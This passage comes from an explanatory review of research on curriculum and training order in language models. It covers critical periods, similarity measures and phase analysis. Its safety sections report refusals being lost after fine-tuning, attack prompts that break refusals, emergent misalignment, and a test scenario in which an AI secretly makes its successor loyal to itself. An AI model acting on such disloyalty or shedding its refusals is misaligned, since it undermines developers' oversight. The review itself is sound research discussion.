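where D is the number of layers and τ sets the speed. The equation for b is the same with a and b exchanged. Both pathways work on the same remaining error, s − a − b, so whatever one learns leaves less for the other.

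With s = 4 and both pathways starting at 0.01, each ends at 2 if nothing interferes. Suppose instead that we block pathway b until a has doubled to 0.02, which is still tiny compared with what there is to learn.

| Layers in each pathway | Final a | Final b |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| Three | 3.76 | 0.24 |

With two layers, both pathways grow by the same percentage, so pathway a keeps its two-to-one lead. With three, the pathway that is ahead also grows by a larger percentage and ends up contributing nearly all of the output. Blocking pathway b at the end of training would change nothing, because the error is zero by then and neither pathway is still learning. A short early disadvantage can therefore be permanent, and extra layers can make a small disadvantage large.

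But this network still gives the right answers, because pathway a learns what pathway b does not. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) distinguishes this winner-take-all effect, which follows deliberate impairment of half of a network, from a general loss of the ability to learn. A critic concerned about performance needs a case in which the whole network ends up worse.

### When later data can correct an early lesson

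In their second experiment, Kleinman and colleagues trained linear networks to fill in the missing entries of a 100-by-100 table, given 2,000 of its 10,000 entries. The missing entries can be worked out only if the table has some regularity. The researchers built each table from a fixed number of independent patterns, and this number is the table's rank. Some networks trained on a table of rank 10 before moving to a simpler one of rank 5.

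Long training on the more complicated table made the networks worse at the simpler one, and the decline was larger in networks with three layers than in those with two. A one-layer network was unaffected, but only because it had never learned to fill in missing entries. Training on an even simpler table, of rank 2, did no harm.

This gives some support to starting simple. With only 2,000 entries, many tables fit the known values, so the network can keep patterns from its earlier practice without making errors on any entry it trains on. When the researchers supplied 3,000 or 4,000 entries for both tables, the early practice no longer mattered, because the additional entries contradicted the leftover patterns and training removed them.

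Pretraining usually resembles the second case, since a model trains on trillions of words, which contain plenty of evidence against an early mistake about grammar. The risk would be greater for subjects that are rarely covered even in text collected from the web. In the linear network, whether an early mistake lasted depended on the later data as well as the early training, but we can't infer from this how much data a language model would need to recover.

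### A second language, early or late

The later people start learning a second language, the less proficient they tend to become. Adults who move abroad rarely lose their first language, but young children can lose theirs completely. One study found that Korean-born adoptees in France no longer recognised Korean, although some had lived in Korea for up to eight years.

*Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether experience alone produces critical period effects. If learning one language makes any learner rigid, as Elman's account of his network implied, language models should show these effects too. The researchers trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa models with about 130 million weights, mainly with German or Finnish as the first language and English as the second, and varied when training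 on the second language began.

| Condition | First part of training | Second part | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | One language | New text in the same language | Speaker of one language |
| Interleaved | Both languages | Both languages | Bilingual from birth |
| Sequential | First language | Second language only | Emigrant who leaves the first language behind |
| Sequential, interleaved | First language | Both languages | Late learner who keeps using the first language |
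| Sequential, less plastic | First language | Second language, with a penalty on changing important weights | Late learner with a mature brain |

Each language had 600 million tokens, and the models made six passes through them in the main experiment. The interleaved and sequential models therefore trained on the same amount of each language and differed only in timing.

Models that started English after German or Finnish did as well at English as models trained on both languages from the start, or slightly better, which is the opposite of the human pattern. They also lost their first language quickly once training on it stopped. Continued practice in the first language prevented this, as the work on forgetting and replay would suggest. When the researchers extended training to 48 passes per language, early and late learners were nearly equal at English, and the late learners still forgot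 their first language despite the longer training on it.

### Adding a critical period by hand

To make the models less plastic, Constantinescu and colleagues used a method called elastic weight consolidation. It adds a penalty to the loss on the second language. Apart from a constant, the total is

L = L₂ + λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where L₂ is the ordinary loss on the second language, θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value at the end of training on the first language, and Fᵢ is its Fisher information at that point. Changing a weight that matters to the first language becomes expensive, while the others remain free to move. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

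The models then showed both human effects together, keeping much of their first language and ending up clearly worse at the second. Training for longer did not remove this limit. A penalty strong enough to preserve the first language fully raised the loss on English by about 1.5, which multiplies perplexity by about 4.5. With a weak penalty, the models learned English better but forgot more of their first language.

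The researchers chose the penalty so that performance in the two languages ended up about equal. The experiment therefore shows that lower plasticity can produce the human pattern, but not that human brains work this way. The researchers conclude that critical periods are not an inevitable result of learning a language well. They think their results are consistent with a biological cause in people but are only weak evidence for one.

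The result without the penalty also calls for caution. The researchers reset the learning rate when the second language began, as developers commonly do in fine-tuning. This gave the late learners larger weight changes and may have hidden some loss of plasticity. GPT-2 also chose the grammatical sentence in only about 75 per cent of BLiMP's pairs, compared with 89 per cent agreement among people, so it may not have learned its first language well enough to become rigid. But the finding fits the common practice of pretraining a model on one kind of data and adapting it to another, which would hardly work if models lost the ability to learn.

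### Why blur may do more harm than delay

The image networks and the language models differ in design and task, so nobody can say for certain why only one group had a natural critical period. But their early training also differed. German is a complete language, and a network that learns it also learns much that is useful for English, such as how to relate a verb to its subject. A blurred picture lacks information that the network needs to sort it correctly, so the network must rely on coarse shapes or memorise individual pictures. These solutions are of little use once the pictures are sharp.

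A delay may even help if the early material shares enough structure with what follows. In a smaller experiment with eleven first languages, Constantinescu and colleagues found that training first on Java, a programming language, led to better English grammar scores than starting with most natural languages. They warn that these differences may be random, but the result is no evidence that a model needs childlike language first.

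Shuffled pretraining doesn't closely match either case, because the mixture includes simple text from the beginning. A critic could still argue that text is itself a blurred version of experience, which leads a model to rely on patterns of words where a child would learn about things. This would be a deficit in content, claim (a), and the reliance on word patterns might persist even if the model were later trained on pictures or actions. The experiments described here don't test that possibility.

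The blur experiment can also be read as evidence against training in stages. The network trained first on blurred pictures, which are simplified versions of the sharp ones, so it in effect followed a curriculum from coarse to fine. The damage occurred because the network stayed too long in the simple stage. Mixing blurred and sharp pictures would probably have avoided this, since the network would have learned from the beginning that detail matters.

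A third effect in humans is closest to the critics' complaint. People who don't get full exposure to any language early in life don't reach full native proficiency later. Constantinescu and colleagues cite strong evidence of this from deaf people who learned their first language late. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) leaves this effect aside because it is difficult to study with computational models, and Constantinescu and colleagues also leave it aside. To show this effect, a model would need a period of experience without language before learning its first language, which a network trained only on text doesn't have.

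### Safety that fine-tuning can remove

Researchers can test claim (d), that values come too late, by training models further on harmless data and checking whether they still refuse harmful requests. If the claim is right, refusals should weaken more in models that learned them only after pretraining than in models that learned them earlier.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested models with 1.7 billion weights in *Safety Pretraining*. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the harm, turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and wrote educational texts about why such requests are wrong. They also inserted a tag into harmful passages so that software could later steer the model away from text it associated with the tag. After pretraining, all the models received the same kind of instruction tuning, including training to refuse, and then refused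 nearly every harmful request.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems unrelated to safety. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterward.

| Pretraining data | Complied after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
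| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with harm tags | About 8% |

This supports the prediction that behaviour taught only at the end of training is easily lost. Restricting the model to harmless text made it less safe, apparently because it never learned how to respond to harmful text. A model trained with the tags only during instruction tuning complied about 30 per cent of the time after the mathematics training, nearly four times as often as the model pretrained with them.

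Maini and colleagues take inspiration from childhood, when adults introduce violence and injustice in settings that explain them. They suggest that later training can't easily reach risks absorbed early in pretraining, which they compare to the inner layers of an onion. But the safety-pretrained models were also trained on far more safety data than instruction tuning could provide, including 100 billion tokens of rewritten text. The results show that the effects of safety data in pretraining can last, but not that the data has to come early in pretraining, because the researchers did not vary its timing within that phase.

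### Starting the safety data at different times

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares models of the same size trained on 600 billion tokens. The researchers introduced safety data at the start, after 20 per cent of the tokens, after 60 per cent, or never. Until then, each model trained only on text rated as safe. This resembles a sheltered childhood followed by explanations of harm, and the researchers compare it with the way people learn language and arithmetic before they learn about wars.

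According to the abstract, starting after 20 to 60 per cent often gives the most robust models. This is true for ordinary text generation, in which the program picks each token at random from the few most likely. The researchers also tested SafeBeam, which develops several continuations at once and discards those that seem likely to lead to the harm tag, and found that the best time to start was usually different.

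| Test | Best start, ordinary generation | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| Against prompts optimised to break the model's refusals | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

So the later start is not best in general, and for robustness after further training, the best starting point is about 20 per cent. "20 to 60 per cent" is also misleading if it suggests a continuous range, because the researchers tested 20 and 60 per cent but nothing in between.

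Sam and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell safe text from harmful text using the activity in a model's last layer. The probe separated the two most cleanly in models that had the safety data from the beginning, especially when the data included the harm tags. Yet those models were not the safest under ordinary generation, so a model can represent the difference between safe and harmful text clearly without acting on it.

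Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a stable grasp of language and concepts before safety lessons can become part of it. Supporters of stages have this kind of prerequisite in mind, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the amount of safety data changed with the timing, even though the sources stayed the same. A model that started on the safety mixture 20 per cent of the way through pretraining trained on it for 480 billion tokens, while one that started at 60 per cent did so for 240 billion. The researchers acknowledge this and reply that more safety data did not consistently make models safer. This rules out the idea that more is always better, but a moderate amount might be best whenever it arrives. They also seem to have pretrained only one model for each timing and set of interventions, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

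### Late lessons about how an AI should behave

The best evidence that models can learn values late in training comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested whether text about AI systems affects how a model behaves when it acts as one. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, then midtrained them on another 50 billion. For some models, about 1 per cent of the text was invented articles, stories and other documents in which an AI faces a difficult choice and behaves well.

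The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each with a good and a bad option for the AI. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. On the main set of questions, the ordinary model chose the bad option 45 per cent of the time, and the model trained with the added documents 9 per cent. The model with the added documents did about as well on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents. After both models had the same post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34 and 9 per cent, so the difference lasted.

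Tice and colleagues then added the documents only near the end, in an extra billion tokens after midtraining, which made up roughly the last 1 per cent of the model's training before post-training. This model got about 500 million tokens of the documents, less than a tenth as many as a model that had them throughout pretraining and midtraining. In this comparison, the model that got them late chose the bad option 15.2 per cent of the time after post-training, and the other model 13.2 per cent. Before post-training, adding the documents late had the larger effect.

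Early exposure to bad examples did not do lasting damage either. A model trained throughout on documents about misbehaving AIs chose the bad option more often than the ordinary model before post-training (51 per cent of the time), but less often afterwards. Some models that got such documents only late in training did stay worse after post-training, so the pattern is the reverse of what we would expect from the onion comparison.

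The test is a simple one in which models choose between two written options rather than act over a long task. Many of the added documents also described situations like those in the questions. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one run per model, so the gap between 13.2 and 15.2 per cent may be due to chance. They also found that the added documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in a much wider range of situations.

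These results conflict less with Maini and colleagues' than they seem to. Tice and colleagues' late documents still came before post-training, as ordinary text for the model to predict, while Maini and colleagues' fragile model learned about the harm tags only during instruction tuning. Developers may therefore need to include values when training the base model, but there is little evidence that they need to do so near the beginning.

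None of these experiments presents moral ideas in a sequence like Kohlberg's stages or the forum essayist's plan. Sam and colleagues come closest, but their sheltered phase has no planned sequence of moral lessons, and the refusals, explanations and moral lessons are all introduced together when it ends. To test the essayist's plan, researchers would need to train one model on a fixed set of moral texts in the proposed order and another on the same texts shuffled over the same part of pretraining, then check which model still behaved well after further training.

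## How would one show that staged training builds a different internal structure?

Two networks can give the same answers by different means, so tests of behaviour can't show whether a staged curriculum changes how a model works inside. Researchers have to compare the networks' internal structure directly. But any two training runs produce somewhat different networks, even if both use shuffled data, so a convincing experiment has to show that staged models differ from shuffled ones by more than shuffled models differ from each other. No published study seems to meet all these requirements. The closest one found that models trained in different orders went through the same phases.

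### Four ways to arrange the same text

Suppose researchers cut a fixed collection of text into passages, score each passage for difficulty, and divide the passages into four blocks. They then train four groups of models, or arms, with several models in each. Every model trains on every passage once, so only the order differs.

| Arm | Order of the text |
|---|---|
| Staged | Easiest block first, hardest last |
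| Reversed | Hardest block first, easiest last |
| Block-shuffled | The same blocks, in a random order that varies from run to run |
| Fully shuffled | All passages in random order |

The researchers should divide the documents into passages before putting the passages in order. Training programs join short documents and split long ones to fill passages of a fixed length, so if the researchers ordered the documents first, each arm of the experiment would train on different passages.

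A difference between the staged and fully shuffled models could come from the easy-to-hard order or from training in blocks, which can make a model forget what it learned earlier. The block-shuffled models train on the same blocks in a different order, so comparing them with the staged models shows the effect of the order alone. The reversed models start with the hardest text. If they develop the same internal structure as the staged models, that structure doesn't come from learning easy text first and building on it.

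The learning rate should stay constant through all four blocks, because a falling rate would weaken the influence of whichever block came last. Every model should then train on the same final stretch of shuffled text, so that the researchers aren't comparing models that have just finished different kinds of text. The learning rate can fall during this stretch, and the researchers should save checkpoints to see whether the difference between the arms fades. If the difference keeps shrinking, it is probably a temporary effect of recent training, but if it levels off, the order has had a more lasting effect.

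### Sorting by difficulty also sorts by source

A difficulty score rarely measures difficulty alone. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) sorted passages from the Pile, a public collection that includes web pages, computer code and scientific papers. When they sorted by word frequency, much of the code from GitHub came early, medical abstracts near the middle, and general web pages late. A model trained in this order might differ from one trained on shuffled passages because it learned programming first, whether or not programming is easy.

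To avoid this, researchers can sort the text by difficulty within each source and give every block the same proportion of each source. If code makes up a tenth of the collection, it should make up a tenth of every block, with the easiest code in the first block. Elgaar and Amiri recommend this kind of matching for future work.

Matching makes the curriculum a weaker version of what the critics propose, because the easiest medical abstract may still be harder than the hardest children's story. The critics could also object that children hear conversation years before they read articles, so the type of text is part of what makes a stage. Researchers could answer this by running the experiment with and without matching. If the effect appears only without matching, it comes from the type of text.

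### What the measurements can miss

The simplest comparison is between the models' predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two sets of probabilities p and q is

KL = Σ p log(p/q)

If one model gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23. Identical predictions give 0. Correlation is a less reliable measure, because two models can rank every word the same way while one is much more confident. Divergence only compares predictions, though, and doesn't show how the models produce them.

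For internal activity, a common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced for comparing networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Researchers run the same sentences through two networks and record the activity of one layer in each. They put the results in tables X and Y, with a row for each sentence and a column for each unit, and subtract each column's average. Then

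CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains the result geometrically. Each network makes some pairs of sentences more alike than others, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two patterns of likeness. It ranges from 0 to 1. Rearranging the units or doubling all the activity leaves it unchanged, which is useful because separate runs rarely store the same information in the same units.

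A small example shows how CKA can mislead. Suppose two networks process four sentences, one for each combination of singular or plural subject and past or present tense. The first network has one unit for number and one for tense, and each responds with +1 or −1. The second network is the same, except that its number unit responds three times as strongly. The CKA between them is 160/(5.66 × 36.2), or 0.78. If the second network had no tense unit, the CKA would be 0.71. The two scores are close, although only removing the tense unit loses information.

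Changing the order of training could lower CKA without changing what the model can do. *Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) cites work by Lampinen and colleagues in which the features a network learned earlier tended to account for more of the variation in its activity. A curriculum could therefore lower CKA just by strengthening some features.

CKA has other weaknesses. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can lower the CKA between representations that are otherwise identical. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), moving a single example can bring CKA close to zero, and CKA can also stay high after a change that cuts accuracy by more than 15 per cent. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) adds that CKA values have no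 intuitive meaning. A CKA of 0.8 between a staged and a shuffled model is therefore uninformative until we know the usual value for two shuffled models. CKA is still useful as one measure among several. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), it tracked differences in probe accuracy across seeds and layers fairly closely, with rank correlations of about 0.9 in the last layer.

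Another method tests whether a path of low loss joins two models. Researchers mix the models' weights in different proportions and measure the loss of each mixture. *BUMP* (2026) gives the usual definition of the loss barrier between models A and B:

barrier = max L((1 − λ)A + λB) − ½(L(A) + L(B))

where L is the loss and λ runs from 0 to 1. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), fine-tuned text classifiers that generalised in the same way had no barrier between them, while those that generalised differently tended to have one. A barrier between staged and shuffled models might therefore indicate that they use different strategies.

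A barrier between two models might not reflect a difference in internal structure, especially if the models started from different random weights. Even the two-weight network that learns to multiply by 4 has a barrier between two solutions that compute the same function. Two larger networks can have the same units in a different order, which also creates a barrier. Researchers should therefore match up the units before they mix the weights. Even then, any remaining barrier may only mean that the match was imperfect.

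Probes test whether a representation contains particular information, such as a word's part of speech. They don't show whether the model uses that information, as the work on safety data illustrated. A flexible enough probe can also learn to label random activity correctly, so researchers need to compare their results with those from a probe of an untrained network.

Researchers can also extract features, which are patterns of activity that respond to something recognisable, such as plural nouns, and match them across checkpoints. This can show when a feature appears and whether later ones seem to build on it, which is close to what critics mean by a foundation. But the results depend on the extraction method, which may extract one feature from the staged model and split its equivalent into three in the shuffled model, so that the feature wrongly seems to be missing.

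The most direct test of how a model does something is ablation, in which researchers disable a component and see what the model can no longer do. Ablation can miss a component's role if a backup takes over. If disabling equivalent components harms grammar in every staged model but hardly affects it in the shuffled ones, the two groups probably process grammar differently.

These measurements can support three conclusions. A training order leaves a trace if researchers can detect it inside the model but it makes no known difference to what the model can do. It gives the model a useful bias if the model then learns faster or generalises better. It produces a new organisation only if the staged model performs a task with different components or steps from a shuffled model. Critics who say that shuffled models lack a foundation need evidence that staging produces a new organisation and that this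 organisation makes the model better.

### How many models the test needs

Suppose researchers have three staged and three fully shuffled models, and a distance for each pair, such as 1 minus CKA. Six models make 15 pairs, of which 9 join models from different arms and 6 join models from the same arm. The natural statistic is

T = (average distance between arms) − (average distance within arms)

The 15 distances are not independent, because each model appears in five of them, so one odd model affects a third of the data. A permutation test avoids this problem by treating the models as the units. The researchers divide the six models into two groups of three in every possible way and calculate T for each division. If order has no effect, the real division is no more likely than any other to produce a large T. The p-value is the share of divisions for which T is at least as large as it was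 for the real arms.

Three models per arm are too few, however large the effect, because six models can form two groups of three in only 10 distinct ways. If every distance within an arm is 0.30 and every distance between arms is 0.36, T is 0.06 for the real arms and slightly below zero for each of the other nine divisions. Even with this perfect separation, the p-value is 1/10, the lowest possible with three models per arm.

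| Seeds per arm | Distinct divisions | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 462 | 0.002 |

For a simple score such as accuracy, researchers can reach a lower p-value by predicting in advance which arm will score higher. Swapping the two arms then counts as a different result, which doubles the number of possible results, so three seeds per arm can reach a p-value of 0.05. This doesn't help with internal structure, because the distance between the arms stays the same when they are swapped.

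Four arms give six pairs to compare. To keep the chance of any false positive across all six tests to at most 5 per cent, the Bonferroni correction requires each p-value to be below 0.05/6, or 0.0083. With five seeds per arm, the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or 0.0079, which is just low enough. Testing several measures as well would require more seeds, or choosing in advance which comparison matters most. Every run also needs its own starting weights, because a staged and a shuffled model that began from the same weights might resemble each other for that reason, making the arms look more similar than they are.

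This would take a lot of computing time. In Elgaar and Amiri's study, training one model with 410 million weights took about 2,730 hours on an A100, a processor widely used for AI. Four arms with five seeds each would mean 20 such runs, or about 54,600 hours.

### How much two shuffled models differ

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the best available measure of ordinary variation between training runs. It adds 45 newly trained models to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each model was trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. The seed determined both the starting weights and how the text was shuffled and packed, so the differences between runs include the effect of random changes in text order.

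Average scores were generally similar across seeds, but individual answers were not. Van der Wal and colleagues compared answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of questions on which two models agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. On two science tests, kappa was about 0.5 from roughly step 10,000 to the end of training, at step 143,000. If answers are spread evenly over four options, this means that two models agree on about 62 per cent of the questions. A researcher who trained one staged and one shuffled model might find that they disagreed on more than a third of the questions and conclude that the curriculum had produced a different kind of mind. Two shuffled models could disagree just as much.

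The models' representations developed more consistently. Van der Wal and colleagues used probes for seven kinds of information, including parts of speech, sentence structure and topic. The probes were penalized for complexity, which makes it harder for them to succeed on random activity. Most of the improvement came between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and this varied little between seeds. If a curriculum clearly changed that timing in several runs, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

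Two of the ten runs at the largest size went badly wrong, with sudden jumps in the loss and lower final scores. If a fifth of all runs did this, an experiment with two arms and one model in each would have a 32 per cent chance of exactly one faulty model, and the fault would look like an effect of training order. Ten runs are too few to estimate the true rate, but these failures are a good reason to distrust any result that depends on single runs.

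To look for phases of training, van der Wal and colleagues used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences. It assumes that at each checkpoint a run is in one of a few hidden states, that each state produces typical measurements, and that the next state depends only on the present one. The joint probability of the measurements x and the states z is

p(x, z) = p(z₁) p(x₁ | z₁) · Π p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁) p(xₜ | zₜ)

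where the product covers every checkpoint after the first. Software estimates the states from the measurements, which here were summaries of the weights, such as their size and spread. The researchers used five states, and stable runs moved through them in order. The table shows the training steps at which the state changed, with the variation between seeds. It leaves out the two faulty runs.

| Size | First change | Second | Third | Fourth |
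|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 160M | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410M | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

In the smaller models, it would be easy to see if a curriculum shifted the timing of a change by 10,000 steps, but at 410 million weights, the timing can differ by more than that from one seed to another.

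### Three linguistic orders and one set of phases

Elgaar and Amiri used the same family of models, the same collection and the same number of tokens to compare random order with three sorted ones. They cut the text into passages of 2,048 tokens and kept the passages identical in every arm. One order used the average age at which people learn the words in a passage, and another used how common the words are in film and television subtitles. The third, verb variation, used

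V = (number of different verbs) / √(total number of verbs)

A passage with 16 verbs, all different, scores 4, while one that repeats the same four verbs scores 1.

In each case, the passages with the lowest scores came first. The resulting orders were less childlike than this suggests. The frequency order began with rare words, and the software gave unknown words a score of zero, so code and tables of numbers tended to come early in all three orders. The passages with the highest verb variation, which came last, were often lists of verbs with their translations. Elgaar and Amiri justify putting low scores first by showing that passages with higher scores were harder for trained models to predict. The average correlation ranged from 0.62 to 0.76, depending on the score.

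Elgaar and Amiri fitted one five-state hidden Markov model to training runs from all four orders, using 14 summaries of the weights. All four orders went through the same sequence of phases, although the model allowed an order to skip a phase or enter one that the others never reached. Only the time in each phase differed. The frequency order spent longer in the second phase, and the age and verb orders spent longer in the third. Elgaar and Amiri conclude that these curricula did not create new phases.

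The sorted orders did make the smallest models more stable late in training. One sign was the gradient noise scale, which compares how much the corrections from different examples vary with the size of the average correction:

B = tr(Σ) / |G|²

Here G is the average gradient, and tr(Σ) is the total variance around it. In models with 14 to 70 million weights, B tended to be higher with random order, so the corrections were noisier.

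The other sign concerned the output layer, which turns the model's internal activity into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In a small model this layer can be too narrow for the task and deteriorate late in training. Elgaar and Amiri tracked this with a quantity called singular entropy,

H = Σ pᵢ log(r pᵢ)

where the r values pᵢ are the relative strengths of the separate patterns that the layer can produce. If two patterns are equally strong, H is 0. If their strengths are 0.9 and 0.1, H is 0.37. With random order, H rose sharply near the end in models of up to 160 million weights, and their loss got worse. The sorted orders mostly prevented this. The orders looked much the same after 10 to 60 billion tokens, so a shorter experiment would have missed the difference.

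The differences in stability had mostly disappeared in models with 410 million weights. A comparison of only random order and verb variation at 1 billion weights also showed only small differences. Results on the grammar tests followed a similar pattern. The table compares random order with verb variation on questions that ask about an object, and random order with frequency order on expressions such as "at least".

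| Size | Questions, random | Questions, verb order | "At least", random | "At least", frequency order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 42.4% | 54.6% | 61.9% | 35.5% |
| 31M | 55.5% | 74.2% | 63.1% | 62.6% |
| 70M | 63.9% | 77.5% | 75.5% | 43.8% |
| 160M | 75.0% | 76.2% | 95.3% | 80.5% |
| 410M | 83.7% | 82.2% | 85.6% | 89.1% |

Elgaar and Amiri chose these BLiMP tests because the differences were large. With 67 sets of sentence pairs and three sorted orders, some large differences will appear by chance. The order based on the age at which people learn words, which is closest to the critics' proposal, had no consistent effect on grammar.

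Elgaar and Amiri also reversed the verb order in the model with 31 million weights. The reversed run was less accurate than the original for most of training and lost its late advantage, so direction made some difference. But its singular entropy ended well below that of the model trained in random order. Sorting in either direction seems to have protected the output layer, which doesn't fit the idea that easy text has to come first.

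This is the strongest evidence so far that reordering ordinary text leaves the broad course of training unchanged, but it is weaker evidence about internal structure. The fourteen summaries describe how large and spread out the weights are, and two models could match on all of them and still process grammar differently. Every arm also had the same falling learning rate, which may have helped produce the shared phases. Van der Wal and colleagues observed that how fast representations changed roughly followed the learning rate.

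The phase model was also fitted only to runs with 14 million weights. Van der Wal and colleagues used phase models fitted to smaller networks to predict how well each run with 410 million weights would do. The phase models for three of the smaller sizes explained at least 96 per cent of the variation, but the one for 14 million weights explained 18 per cent. Most of the variation came from the two faulty runs, so this mainly tested how well the phase models detected failures, but it suggests that the smallest networks are a poor guide to the larger ones.

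Elgaar and Amiri trained models with three seeds per order at 14 and 31 million weights, and apparently did one run per order at the larger sizes. They did not match the sources across blocks or end every model's training with the same stretch of shuffled text. On this evidence, sorted text gives small models a useful bias towards stability, but there is no sign of a new internal organisation.

### A trace of what came last

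The order of training can leave traces in a model that persist through a good deal of later training on mixed data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with about 1 billion weights on six sets of questions and answers, one after another, with five passes through each. The questions were about famous people, but the researchers replaced each name with a made-up one so that the model could not answer from its earlier training. They then asked a new kind of question about each name and recorded the model's internal activity.

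The average activity for the six sets lay roughly along a straight line, in the order of training. A linear probe could distinguish names in the first set from names in the last with more than 90 per cent accuracy, including names the probe had not been trained on. When the researchers trained a model on all six sets mixed together from the start, the probe did no better than guessing. After further fine-tuning, a model trained on two sets in turn could itself report which set a name came from with about 80 per cent accuracy.

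The line mainly reflected how recently the model had trained on a set. Training again on an earlier set moved it to the recent end. More training also moved a set in the same direction, with 15 passes moving it further than 5. The researchers checked 13 simpler statistics, including several related to the model's confidence, and none fully explained the result.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues then trained the model for 30 more passes on all six sets shuffled together, so each name got six times as much training in this mixed phase as in the sequential one. The probe's accuracy fell to about 63 per cent, still above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers suggest that gradient descent puts no pressure on the model to remove a distinction that does not interfere with the task.

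The study found a trace of the training order, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses this information, or that learning the sets in another order would have changed its answers. It also involved fine-tuning, and the researchers leave open whether the same thing happens when a model trains from scratch. In the proposed experiment, then, a difference that outlasts the final stretch of shuffled text would not be enough to show a new organisation. CKA might not detect a trace like this, because the plane that best separated the six averages held only about 1 per cent of the variation in the model's activity.

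Other work suggests that training order can affect what a model is able to do with its knowledge, beyond leaving a trace of the order itself. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt in which the order could determine whether a model was able to combine two facts to reach a conclusion.

### Brackets before words

The clearest case of early training that shapes a model's later components uses material unlike anything children learn from. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models on strings of brackets before any English text. In the most useful kind of string, every opening bracket must be closed, but brackets of different types may cross, as in "( [ ) ]". To predict such a string, a model has to keep track of several open brackets at once, much as a reader keeps track of a subject while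 waiting for its verb.

A model with 1 billion weights normally needed 1.63 billion tokens to reach a certain loss on web text. When it was trained on brackets first, it needed 1.10 billion in total, about 33 per cent fewer. In a smaller model, a short period of training on brackets helped more than the same amount of additional English. Random strings and repetitive strings made the model worse. Strings that matched the brackets in how often each symbol followed the one or two before it, but ignored the rule, helped less than the real ones. The benefit therefore depended on the structure of the strings. After a certain point, more training on brackets harmed the model's English.

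Hu and colleagues then looked for the components responsible. Transformers have many attention heads, small units that pass information from one word to another. After the bracket training, they identified the half of the heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. They then trained the model on English and tested it with only those heads working, replacing the activity of the others with its average. The model predicted English and judged grammar better with those heads than with a random half, and much better than with the half that mattered less for brackets. It still did worse than the complete model, so the remaining heads had also learned something useful.

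The model evidently reused for English some of the components it had developed for brackets. This useful bias has a visible mechanism, and it is the best support in this literature for the idea that early training can provide a foundation. Hu and colleagues also cite Mueller and Linzen (2023), who found that pretraining on child-directed speech prepared models to learn the hierarchical structure of sentences better than standard training text did. So the simple speech that children hear may provide some of the same preparation.

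Neither result isolates the effect of training order. Hu and colleagues added brackets to the training data but did not train a model with the brackets mixed into the English, which they acknowledge might work better. The benefit was also uneven, since the models that started with brackets did worse on some of the grammar tests.

The experiment doesn't establish a new organisation either, because the researchers compared different heads within one model. A model trained only on English may concentrate its grammar in a similar set of heads. To find out, researchers could train several models on brackets first, several with the same brackets mixed into the English, and several with no brackets. They would identify the grammar heads in each model by the same method, then check whether disabling them caused a different pattern of errors in the first group than in the other two.
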